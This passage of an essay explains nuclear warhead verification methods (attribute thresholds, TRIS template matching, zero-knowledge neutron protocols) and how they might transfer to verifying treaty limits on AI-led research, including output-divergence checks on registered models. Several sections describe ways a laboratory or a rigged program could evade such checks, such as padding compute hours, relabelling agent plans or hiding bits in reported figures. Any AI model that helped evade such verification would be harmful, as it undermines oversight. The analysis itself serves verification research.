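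The conflict may be milder than it appears in the table. The sample with a ratio of 16.7 is more than 13 standard deviations above the pass mark, so its owner could accept a mark of 10.5, or even 12, with little added risk of failing. But only the host knows how far its warheads are from the mark. If it strongly opposes 10.5, the inspector may reasonably guess that its warheads are close to that value. Negotiating error rates can therefore reveal some of the secret before anyone takes a measurement.

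### What repeated tests give away

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and less if the inspector can predict it. An inspector who is 98 per cent sure of a green light learns, on average, about 0.14 bits from seeing the result.

The halving trick that would locate a warhead's plutonium mass works equally well on its isotope ratio. Imagine that an inspector knows the ratio is between 5 and 25 and may reset the threshold after every answer. The true value is 16.7. A test at 15 gives green, 20 gives red, 17.5 gives red and 16.25 gives green, so after four answers the ratio must lie between 16.25 and 17.5. Ten answers would narrow the range to about 0.02, a thousandth of its original width. (A real device with scattered readings would need several tests at each of the later steps.)

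Most of this power comes from choosing each threshold based on the previous answer. If the parties instead fixed ten evenly spaced thresholds in advance, the ten answers would only place the ratio in one of eleven intervals, each nearly 2 wide. This would cut the disclosure from ten bits to about 3.5, which is still far more than most hosts would want to give away.

A single fixed threshold can also leak information, because readings of the same item vary. If the device with a pass mark of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 tests one item 100 times and the light is green 84 times, the item's ratio must be about one standard deviation above the mark, where 84 per cent of readings pass. The inspector can conclude that the ratio is about 10.5, give or take 0.15, even though the device never displayed a number. Testing 100 warheads of one model once each would reveal much the same information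 if their plutonium had the same composition.

Repeated tests also help a dishonest host. The item at 9.5 has a 16 per cent chance of passing a single test. If the host may keep trying until the light turns green, the chance of a pass rises to 58 per cent with up to five attempts.

The parties therefore have to fix the number of tests beforehand, as well as the threshold. Read-only memory can keep the thresholds from being changed, as in MacArthur's design, but a limit on the number of tests is harder to build into the machine. A box that deletes everything after each result has no record of having measured the same container earlier, so people have to count the tests.

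As with the mass threshold, setting this threshold far below the true value protects the host but lets poorer material pass. U.S. Department of Energy (2017) described the balance between protecting information and providing enough of it as the overarching lesson of many years of joint American and British research. Choosing a threshold is a small example of that balance.

### A program that reads research records

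For AI research, the counterpart of the electronic unit would be a fixed program that reads a laboratory's records and outputs only "above" or "below". Suppose a treaty caps AI-led work at 30 per cent of research, weighted by computing time. The program classifies each task in the quarter as AI-led or not, using the agreed coding rule, and calculates the AI-led share of total computing hours. If AI-led tasks used 260,000 of a million hours, the share is 26 per cent, so the program outputs "below" and erases its working memory.

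Much of the American cabinet's design would carry over to inspecting AI research because it limits what a computer can release, whatever data the computer holds. The cap could sit in read-only memory, the answer could leave by a one-way link whose signal changes once per quarter, and a relay could cut the power if someone opened the door. The parties could run made-up records through the program to check whether it calculates the right share, much as inspectors were to watch the cabinet measure harmless samples with its doors open.

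Repetition would be less of a problem in one respect, because a program with no random steps gives the same answer every time it reads the same records. Running it 100 times reveals no more than running it once. But the inspector could learn more by changing which records it reads. If the answer is "above" for the whole laboratory and "below" once one project is left out, the inspector has learned that the project contains a good deal of AI-led work. The parties would therefore have to fix the input as well as the cap, by requiring that the program read every record from the quarter in one run.

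Other parts of the nuclear method have no equivalent outside physics. The plutonium ratio is robust because a steel wall weakens both peaks almost equally, but a laboratory can change one side of its research fraction without changing the other. If AI-led tasks used 300,000 of a million hours, adding 200,000 hours of routine jobs under human plans would lower the share from 30 to 25 per cent. Those hours would cost money, but a large laboratory probably has some useful routine work to fill them.

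The device's makers could also estimate how large their errors were likely to be, because counting errors follow a known law and others had already established the ratios of the 2014 reference samples. No one can supply a real research project whose AI-led share is certified as 26 per cent. Made-up records can show that the program follows the coding rule, but not that the rule gives the right answer for real work. If the program misclassifies a certain kind of task, it will do so every quarter, and giving it more records will not correct the error.

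The AI version could be looser in one respect. A warhead's isotope ratio is itself secret, but Anthropic has already published its AI-led share, and a laboratory needs to protect the underlying records. It might therefore agree to release the share as a whole percentage, so that an inspector could tell 29 per cent from 3 and see the share rising several quarters before it reached the cap. Each quarterly figure would carry less than seven bits, or under 28 bits a year. A rigged program could still hide a message in the digits, but at that rate it would take more than five centuries to leak a page of code.

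## Comparing an item with a trusted reference

A threshold tests one property at a time, and the two sides have to agree on a number for each. They can avoid that negotiation by comparing each warhead with a template, the stored measurement of a trusted item of the same model. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a machine for doing this, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), around 2000. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the most prominent machine of this kind.

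### Seventeen numbers for a warhead

TRIS detects gamma rays with a sodium iodide crystal about five centimetres across. The crystal blurs together peaks that a germanium detector would separate, but this matters less for a comparison because the device doesn't need to calculate an isotope ratio.

*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how to make a template from the reference item. The operators cover the detector with a tungsten shield and record the background radiation. Thorium from welding rods provides two peaks at known energies, which the processor uses to set its energy scale. The operators then remove the shield and measure the reference item. The processor sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands and subtracts the background from each. The resulting 17 counts, with their uncertainties, are the template.

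Next, the two sides must ensure that nobody can replace the template. Each supplies a random number on a memory chip, and the processor combines the two numbers into a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs the template with the private key. Changing even one count later would invalidate the signature, which the processor checks with the public key. Neither side can work out the private key from its own random number, and the key disappears when the power goes off. The signed template goes onto a chip that accepts data only once.

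To test a later item, the processor checks the signature, measures the item and compares the two sets of counts. In each band it divides the difference, d, by the expected uncertainty, σ. It squares the results and averages them over the n bands:

score = (1/n) × Σ (dᵢ/σᵢ)²

Statisticians call this a reduced chi-square. Two items of the same type should score about 1, because random variation makes a typical band differ by about one σ. TRIS reports a match if the score is below 4.

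The uncertainty includes an allowance for differences between genuine items. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) lists this allowance for each band. The allowance is 1 per cent around the main plutonium-239 peaks but 20 per cent around a peak of americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. The list has 14 figures because it combines two bands and omits two others where calibration errors or normal variation would overwhelm the comparison.

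Suppose thirteen of these each differ by one σ. If the fourteenth differs by six σ, the score is (13 + 36)/14 = 3.5, and the item matches. If it differs by seven σ, the score is 4.4, and the item doesn't match.

A limit of 4 favours the host. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, a genuine item will score above 4 only about once in a million measurements. A decoy whose true counts were off by 1.5σ in every band would average 3.25 and usually pass. But it would be hard to build, because with precise counts it would have to match the real weapon's counts to within about 3 per cent in half of the bands.

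### What the tests found

Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, began using an earlier Sandia instrument in 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in closed containers. In 1997 Sandia showed that template matching could work while displaying only unclassified information, but that version ran on a laptop, which inspectors could not easily check.

Fetter and Rusek (2006) report that when TRIS operators compared a weapon with a template from another weapon of the same type, the score was consistently about 1. Other types of weapons and components clearly did not match. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, likewise report that TRIS reliably identified several types at Pantex.

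*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises a demonstration of three other template instruments at Pantex. They could clearly distinguish between types of weapon, but telling apart individual weapons of the same type was very difficult. Because a match doesn't establish which individual weapon was measured, the parties also need seals and records to stop a host from presenting one warhead twice. Tewell also notes that designers need many like and unlike items to find out how tight the tolerance can be.

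These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing genuine weapons and components with each other, and none of the accounts mentions a decoy built to fool the instrument. Glaser and Göttsche (2016), in *Low-resolution Gamma-ray Spectrometry for an Information Barrier Based on the Template-Matching Approach*, say the method may be weak because it responds mainly to isotopes near an object's surface. According to Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, 2.4 millimetres of plutonium absorbs half of the gamma rays at 600 keV. Only about 6 per cent of those starting a centimetre deep would escape, even by the shortest route. A thin plutonium shell around a core of another material might therefore look much like a solid piece of plutonium. Glaser and Göttsche suggested putting polyethylene in front of the detector to catch some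 important kinds of cheating.

Uranium weapons may give off too few gamma rays for a useful template. An instrument at Oak Ridge National Laboratory avoids this problem by using an outside radiation source to cause fission in the weapon. In a blind test it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, but Yan and Glaser found no sign that anyone had combined it with an information barrier.

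### A secret that has to be kept

The Norwegian-British box erases its data after every measurement, but a template has to be kept for as long as the parties want to use it, perhaps for decades. Throughout that time, the host worries that someone will steal the template, and the inspector worries that someone will replace it with a different one.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) lets the host and the inspector share control of the reference template. The idea began with a thought experiment in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) about an inspector who could see everything, send out one bit and then have their memory erased. Brookhaven replaced this inspector with a germanium detector and a purpose-built computer. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted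 Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, explain that the host controls a memory card holding the template and the inspector supplies another card with the data needed to unscramble it, so the computer needs both cards to make a comparison. The laboratory's *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that American exercises used CIVET on warheads and their components.

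A signature like the one in TRIS protects the template from changes, but it also prevents the parties from showing part of the template to the inspector. Glaser and colleagues proposed recording the template on punched cards instead. The parties could then cover a card with a mask that shows only one agreed feature, such as the total count in a particular band.

*Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) suggests placing other radioactive sources beside the reference item so that the recorded spectrum would no longer be sensitive. The parties would have to guard those sources and reuse them for each comparison. If the sources decayed too much between comparisons, a genuine weapon could fail the comparison. The idea was still a concept in 2019, and Sandia has continued to improve the standard machine. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*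 (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that puts the secret and non-secret electronics in separate sealed enclosures.

### Templates against attributes

| | Attributes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| The parties agree on | A threshold for each property | A tolerance for the whole comparison |
| A pass means | The item meets every threshold | The item closely resembles the reference |
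| Needed before the first test | Declared properties | A genuine reference item of each model |
| Secret kept between tests | None | The template |

Comparing an object with a template tests more of its properties than attribute tests do. The plain 600-gram cylinder that would pass all six plutonium attribute tests would almost certainly fail against a warhead template, because the amount of plutonium, its shape and the materials around it all affect the counts. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a regime with many items of the same type, while attributes suit a mixture of items with similar features. They add that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat.

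American developers nevertheless shifted towards attributes in the 1990s, because they needed a way to check plutonium bound for the storage site at Mayak and the two governments had not settled how to handle the secret information in templates. A template is also only as reliable as its reference item. If the inspector does not choose the reference at random from deployed missiles, the host could supply a decoy, and every later copy of that decoy would match.

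A template needs no published threshold, but the result of the comparison can still leak information. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues simulated a device that accepted either of two legitimate items, one containing cobalt-60 and the other yttrium-88. The host wanted to hide which one it had. The device reported only "valid" or "invalid", based on the count in one energy range. With a wide tolerance, the answer could reveal nearly 0.8 of the one bit needed to identify the ingredient, if the inspector's prior knowledge was the worst possible for the host. A narrow tolerance in the same design revealed very little. The parties therefore have to check the tolerance for leaks as well as for errors.

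### A registered model as the reference

An AI model is a good candidate for a reference item because a laboratory can make any number of identical copies. Suppose a treaty lets a laboratory use only a registered model in its research, and the two sides keep a sealed copy of that model under joint control.

Inspectors could compare models by their cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes. If someone changes one digit in one of a model's billions of weights, about half the bits in its hash will change. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ.

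TRIS uses this kind of comparison on its own software. The inspector types in a key, the processor hashes the key together with the software, and the hash must exactly match the result from an identical processor known to be correct. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, a rigged processor can't simply display an old result.

Exact matching is too strict for a model in everyday use. Further training changes the hash, and so does storing the weights with less precision to save memory, although the model then behaves much the same. Exact matching also doesn't show which model is in use, since a laboratory could keep the registered file on a disk and run its research agents on a different one. To find that out, the inspector has to compare the running model's outputs with those of the registered model.

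### Allowing for honest differences in outputs

Rerunning a model on the same input often gives different text, even when nobody has cheated. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs.

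The "divergence from reference" method measures how far an output departs from what the registered model would have produced. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random numbers to the scores, generated from a starting value called a seed, and chooses the token with the highest total. An inspector with the same model and seed can feed the recorded text back in, recalculate the totals and see which token the software should have chosen.

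If the recorded token's total is 9.41 and the winning token's is 9.43, the shortfall of 0.02 is probably due to rounding, but a shortfall of 3 would be suspicious. The inspector averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the average with a limit based on honest runs, much as TRIS allows for variation between genuine warheads.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three openly available models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The researchers measured detection with a score on which 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered outputs, while allowing false alarms on at most 1 per cent of honest batches:

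| Change to the model or its settings | What detection required |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in only 4 bits each | A score above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| Less precise storage of the model's working memory | Usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Slightly more randomness in choosing tokens | Not reliable for the largest model across different chips; a few thousand tokens on matching equipment |

Three hundred tokens is only a few paragraphs, so an inspector could detect the crudest of these changes from a single answer. The smallest changes are harder to detect because an altered model usually still chooses the expected token.

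The results depend heavily on which runs are treated as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one widely used software package out of their main comparison because its normal deviations were about as large as those from the less precise working memory. Parties to a treaty would have to either allow the package and miss some alterations, or exclude it and make any laboratory using it change its software.

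The main experiments altered numerical precision, seeds and the way the software chose tokens, but they did not swap in a different model or a copy with extra training, the substitutions an inspector would worry about most. A different model should be easier to detect than a change in precision. But a copy with a little extra training in AI research might behave almost normally on other subjects, so the inspector would need to sample outputs from research work.

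A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit weights with just two tokens. But a laboratory could take text from an unregistered model, run it through the registered one and submit the resulting record. This version can therefore confirm that the registered model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Sampling also limits what the inspector can find. Suppose a laboratory uses an unregistered model for 1 per cent of its recorded outputs, and the inspector checks 300 chosen at random, each long enough to judge by itself. The chance that the sample includes none of the unregistered model's outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the laboratory uses the model for only one output in a thousand, the chance rises to 74 per cent, so the inspector could easily miss a few important decisions.

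As of August 2026, engineers were trying the method on real equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot that combines DiFR with devices recording network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gave no results. It also described a separate test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes its findings, including failures. Such attacks would better show how verification might work under a treaty than the DiFR experiments, in which the main attempt at deception was adjusting the randomness of an altered model.

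### Research projects without a reference

Warheads of one model share a design, but no two research projects are alike. One may take an afternoon and another six months, and a researcher may change the question halfway through. The parties could store the records of a past project that people clearly led as a template, but they would have no physical reason to expect another human-led project to resemble it. A laboratory's normal practice also changes quickly. At Anthropic, a template from February 2026 would have been badly out of date by August.

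The parties could instead register the agent set-ups that researchers use. An **agent set-up** consists of a model, its standing instructions, the tools it can operate and the actions that require human permission. Apart from the model, these are mostly short text files, which are easy to hash. If the registered set-up has no tool for starting a training run, a match shows that the agent could not have started one by itself. But a match does not show how much of the research the agent led, because a researcher can ask the same agent to draw a graph or to devise a new training method. Every software update would also require a new registration.

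An **approved training script** would specify more. Amodo gives training with agreed code and data as an example of a claim that inspectors might verify. An inspector could rerun a short part of the training from one saved copy of the model and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. Tests would be needed to decide how close is close enough, because DiFR's error rates apply to inference, while rounding differences in training can build up from one step to the next. This method might work well for a large run with a fixed plan, but it would suit exploratory research badly, since researchers often experiment by changing the script. The parties could let some settings vary within limits, but they would then be testing attributes again. A matching script also doesn't show whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

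A **list of permitted tasks** comes closest to describing conduct. It might allow agents to fix software errors and run experiments that a person has planned, but not to choose the next experiment. Someone still has to judge whether each request fits the list, whereas comparing gamma-ray counts doesn't require that kind of judgment. A researcher could also get around the list by copying the agent's plans, as easily as they could get around a cap on AI-led work. If they took the plan for each of fifty small experiments from the agent's previous report, every request would match the list even though the agent had chosen the experiments.

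Of the four claims about AI research, a template best supports the one about a registered model. A hash can identify an exact copy, and output matching can test whether that copy wrote the recorded text. A template partly supports the inference claim, because the inspector can confirm that the sampled outputs came from inference but cannot rule out that the chips did training between samples. For the claim that a named person approved every training run, a hash can show that the script that ran matches the one the person signed. A template gives almost no support to the claim about AI's share of research, because the same model, agent and script could appear whether a person or the AI led the project.

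## Comparing two objects without recording the secret

The parties have to guard a stored template for as long as they use it and trust the processor that reads it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed avoiding both problems by arranging the measurement so that the secret never appears in the data. The inspector could then examine every detector reading.

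### Proving a claim without explaining it

Most proofs show why a statement is true. Someone can prove that 91 is not prime by writing it as 7 × 13, but this also gives away the factors. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince another person that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser and colleagues explain that such a proof needs interaction and randomness. The verifier makes choices the prover can't predict, and one of those choices will probably expose a prover who is lying. The verifier can never be completely certain, but can get as close to certainty as they like by repeating the procedure.

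In their example, Alice has two small bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a large number at random and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in those as well.

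If both buckets now hold 5,837 marbles, the bags almost certainly matched. Bob still doesn't know whether each bag held 37 marbles or 52, because he never saw how many marbles the last two buckets held beforehand. Alice could have cheated by preparing one unequal pair of buckets to offset the difference between the bags, but this would have worked only if Bob left that pair unopened, a one in ten chance.

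The 2012 design followed this example closely. The two detectors in each pair would start from the same random value and keep only a few binary digits of their counts, so their readings would look random until someone subtracted one from the other, but no such detector existed. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), by the same three researchers, replaced the random starting value with a carefully chosen one that a simple existing detector could hold. They published the protocol in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

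### Bringing every detector to the same total

In the revised design, a generator fires fast neutrons through the closed container at an array of detectors on the other side. Denser parts of the item inside stop more neutrons, so the detector counts form an image much like an X-ray. An image of a warhead is highly secret.

Before the inspection, the host loads each detector with the complement of the image. If the two sides have agreed on a total of 10,000 counts and the host knows that a genuine item lets 2,000 neutron counts through at one position, it preloads that detector with 8,000. It preloads a detector behind a thinner part, where 5,000 get through, with 5,000. After the measurement, both detectors read about 10,000. When all the detectors read 10,000, the image is blank, and the inspector learns nothing new from it because both parties knew the number in advance.

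The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid on the verge of boiling. When an energetic neutron hits a droplet, it can turn into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The bubbles accumulate, so their number reflects the tube's total exposure to these neutrons. The tube contains no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could tap.

The randomness of the counts also has to be the same everywhere. When neutrons arrive at random and the average count is N, the count varies around that average with a standard deviation of √N, and therefore a variance of N. This is called Poisson noise. The variances of independent counts add up. If the host makes the preload by exposing the detector to neutrons, the preload has Poisson noise too. A preload of 8,000 and an exposure of 2,000 then have a combined variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, as do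 a preload of 5,000 and an exposure of 5,000.

A host that put exactly 8,000 bubbles in the tube would give away the secret, because only the exposure would still vary:

| Counts the item lets through | Preload | Average total | Standard deviation with a noisy preload | Standard deviation with an exact preload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 71 |
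| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 95 |

With exact preloads, an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could work out the image from the scatter, although every average was 10,000.

Now suppose the container holds a fake that lets 5,250 neutrons through to a detector, 5 per cent more than the 5,000 the real item would let through. The detector ends at about 10,250 counts, which is 2.5 standard deviations too high. This would not be conclusive for a single detector, since about 1 in 80 readings of a real item is at least that far off in either direction. But if 100 detectors were all 250 counts too high, their sum would be 25,000 too high with a standard deviation of only 1,000, which chance could not explain.

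Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection of a British test object, a set of concentric rings that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. The simulated fake had lead rings in place of the tungsten ones. The researchers set the test so that 5 per cent of genuine items would fail and need a second measurement. With an agreed total of only 1,000 counts, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of missing the fake below 1 per cent.

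### Why the inspector chooses at random

A dishonest host could prepare a preload that compensates for the fake. In the example, the host would preload the detector with 4,750 counts instead of 5,000, so that the fake's 5,250 would bring the total to 10,000. To prevent this, the inspection always includes a reference item that the inspector has good reason to think is genuine. The host offers two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use with each item.

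If the inspector puts the dishonest set behind the fake, both items pass. If the sets are swapped, the reference item ends at 9,750 and the fake at 10,250. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 3 per cent chance (½⁵) over five rounds with new preloads each time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 per cent.

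Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the host's odds of cheating undetected with larger groups of items. With one reference item and nine others, the host's best chance under their assumptions is to make all nine fakes and supply nine preloads that match the fakes and one honest preload. The host escapes detection if the inspector gives the honest preload to the reference item, a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise, at least one item is paired with the wrong preload. If the measurement misses such a mismatch at most 10 per cent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. More rounds would reduce this chance.

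They also considered a host that gives every detector a preload halfway between the honest and the dishonest value. The random choice is then useless because all the sets are the same, but the reference item and the fake both end up slightly off, at 9,875 and 10,125 in the example. Each error is half as large as before, so the inspector needs about four times as much data to detect it with the same confidence.

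### Cubes under a hood

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They stacked two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, and they repeated it ten times for each arrangement to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

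When the arrangement matched the reference, the readings scattered around the agreed total as chance would predict. The researchers also tested four altered arrangements. Swapping the left and right sides, adding a steel cube and removing one each produced differences that chance would cause less than once in a million billion tries. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, because a matching item would produce a difference at least that large about once in 77 tries. The researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

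The experiment showed that real detectors can add a preload and an exposure accurately enough to produce a blank picture. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect a good fake, since swapping a whole two-inch cube gave only a borderline result. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

The noise was also larger than in the ideal protocol. Readings of the matching arrangement scattered by about 51 bubbles, when Poisson noise alone would have given about 35. Much of the difference came from uncertainty in the detector calibration and in the reference image used to calculate the preloads. The uncertainty in the image depends on the secret item, so it could leak information if an inspector tested many genuine items. The host can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the reference item for longer before the inspection.

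A more basic objection, raised by Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, is that fast neutrons scatter in almost the same way from most of the heaviest elements. A fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes might therefore produce nearly the right image. The Princeton group has proposed measuring at several neutron energies to make the method more sensitive to materials.

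### Hiding the isotopes with a secret foil

In 2016 Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a method based on isotopes instead, using nuclear resonance fluorescence, in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at a few sharply defined energies and then emit gamma rays themselves. A gamma-ray beam covering a wide range of energies passes through the item and then hits a foil made of the same isotopes. The more uranium-238 the item contains, the fewer gamma rays at uranium-238's energies reach the foil, and the fewer the foil emits at those energies.

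Lead shields block the detectors' view of the item, so they measure only the gamma rays coming from the foil. The host keeps the foil's composition secret. Suppose the item lets through half of the gamma rays at one energy, and the detectors register 4 out of every million that reach the foil. The detectors then register 2 for every million that enter the item. An item that let through only a quarter would give the same result with a foil that produced 8 per million, so the inspector can't tell these cases apart. But if the foil stays in place while someone swaps the reference item for another, any change in the foil's glow must come from the item.

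*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) reports a test of the idea and states that it is not zero-knowledge. The inspector sees the foil's whole spectrum, in which one isotope produces several peaks. These might provide enough equations to solve for both the foil and the item. The host can counter this by adding plates of warhead material to the item without telling the inspector how thick they are, so that the inspector can calculate only an upper limit. The team left such plates out of its tests to save beam time.

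Hecla and Danagoulian looked for a method that was as sensitive to isotopes as the MIT design and as secure as the Princeton one. They chose epithermal neutrons, which are far slower than those from the Princeton generator. Each isotope of uranium and plutonium strongly absorbs neutrons at its own set of energies, in the range of a few electronvolts. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival time shows their energy. To hide the shape of a plutonium part, the host would add a mask that is thick where the part is thin, so that every neutron crosses the same total thickness. This method existed only as a simulation, in which 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium.

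In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) replaced the elaborate mask with a flat filter of secret composition and the imaging array with a single detector. A single detector doesn't record shape, so the inspector has both items turned to random angles and compares them again. The host supplies a new filter for each angle, because an inspector who saw several angles through one filter could start to work out the geometry. Engel and Danagoulian did not claim that this is a zero-knowledge proof either, but aimed to protect most of the useful information. In simulations with a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium, the measurements were consistent with an item of any mass from zero to well above what a weapon needs.

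Their experiment used a large accelerator and a detector about 15 metres from the target, whereas Kowitt and colleagues used a compact generator with the detector two metres away, and added the analog information barrier. The circuit counted neutrons in only two short windows after each pulse. Neutrons arriving 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse have energies at which uranium-235 absorbs strongly. Those arriving after 95 to 105 microseconds have energies at which neither uranium isotope in the test does. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The circuit discarded most of the spectrum, and a foil of partly enriched uranium, which served as the secret filter, disguised the rest.

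In the published results below, σ stands for one standard deviation of the difference between two measurements:

| Experiment | Objects | Measuring time | Result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vavrek and colleagues | Depleted uranium compared with lead or a half-lead mixture | About an hour per object | Lead differed by 7.9 to 10.7σ, the mixture by 4.6σ and a genuine copy by 1.7σ | Plutonium, changes of shape |
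| Engel and Danagoulian | Cylinders of molybdenum and tungsten, and a box of the same materials | About five minutes per measurement | Both wrong mixtures failed immediately, the box failed once turned by 45 degrees, and genuine copies passed | Uranium and plutonium |
| Kowitt and colleagues | Highly enriched uranium compared with depleted uranium | 12 to 74 minutes per window | Ratios of 0.372 and 0.482, a difference of 6σ | Plutonium, changes of shape |

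All three experiments distinguished simple objects with very different compositions. None used a warhead or a realistic copy of one, so their measuring times don't apply directly to warheads. A thick warhead would need more beam, and Vavrek and colleagues estimated that their equipment would have had to run for more than a year for their hardest case, a design containing plutonium and uranium. They calculated that a dedicated facility with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors could take the measurement in about five hours per orientation, for around 5 million dollars. The explosives in a complete weapon stop nearly all epithermal neutrons, so to use the epithermal method, the host would first have to take the weapon apart and present the plutonium part separately. The inspector would need to be sure that nobody had exchanged the part on the way.

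### What can still go wrong

Like template matching, all of these methods depend on a genuine reference item. Inspectors would choose it from a deployed missile at short notice, since a country is unlikely to keep dummies on the missiles it relies on. In template matching, a stored template can replace the reference after one measurement, but these methods need the reference itself at later inspections, which adds to the work of guarding and tracking it.

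The neutron source also needs close control. If it delivers 15 per cent more neutrons than agreed, a detector that should gain 5,000 counts gains 5,750, and one that should gain 2,000 gains 2,300. An honest item would fail, and the inspector would also receive the secret image, because the excesses of 750 and 300 are in the same proportion as the counts the host wanted to hide. Drift of this size is realistic, since count rates for identical set-ups differed by more than 15 per cent on one day of the 2026 experiment, a day that Kowitt and colleagues left out of their main result. In the Princeton protocol, both parties monitor the source with their own equipment and end the exposure once the source has delivered the agreed number of neutrons.

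The bubble detectors must not show which bubbles are new. An inspector who could tell new bubbles from preloaded ones could count only the new ones and obtain the image. Glaser raised this issue in Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*. The preloaded bubbles must not age visibly before the inspection, and the temperature must stay steady because it changes how easily the droplets boil. The host must also keep the preloaded tubes covered until the exposure ends, since the preloads are as secret as the warhead. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) presents passive sensors designed to be easy to authenticate.

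Zero knowledge also depends on the host making no mistakes. If the host prepares the wrong preload, or the item is slightly out of its planned position, the picture is no longer blank and the deviations carry information about the design. Small manufacturing differences between two genuine warheads have the same effect. Glaser and colleagues suggested that the host could shuffle the detectors between the exposure and the count. The inspector would then see that some readings were off but not where in the warhead the difference was. But shuffling would also hide patterns that could help expose a fake, such as a cluster of high readings in one place.

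The Princeton and MIT methods remove much of the need to trust a computer that holds the secret, but the parties must instead control a neutron or gamma-ray source, a set of detectors or foils, and a reference warhead. This seems a good trade for the host, which no longer has to worry that a hidden program will leak a spectrum. The benefit to the inspector is less clear until someone tests the methods on realistic objects.

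### Why research records are different

Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested in 2014 that the same approach could compare other kinds of confidential data without measuring them. Philippe and colleagues gave forensic DNA analysis as an example. DNA is a natural candidate because it is a physical substance, and its molecules react the same way regardless of what its owner wants. The nuclear method depends on two properties that records of AI research lack.

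Neutron exposures add up, so once new bubbles have joined the old ones in a tube, nobody has to record how many there were of each. Project logs can't be combined this way. A laboratory can't add a "complement" to a log of prompts, code and approvals and get a result that reveals only whether the log matches a reference. It would also have no reference log, because research projects differ so much.

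A digital version of the marble game is easy to devise because numbers from the logs can be added. Suppose two sites of a laboratory each claim 260,000 hours of AI-led work in a quarter. The laboratory could add the same secret random number to both figures and let the inspector compare the sums. If the sums matched, the inspector would know that the figures were equal without learning what they were. But the laboratory would have written down both figures itself, so a match would not show that they were accurate.

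The more serious difference is in whether the test can detect a fake. A fake warhead still absorbs neutrons according to its shape and materials, so the measurement may expose it. But if a scientist labels an agent's plan as her own, no measurement or random choice will distinguish the record from an accurate one.

### Proofs about calculations

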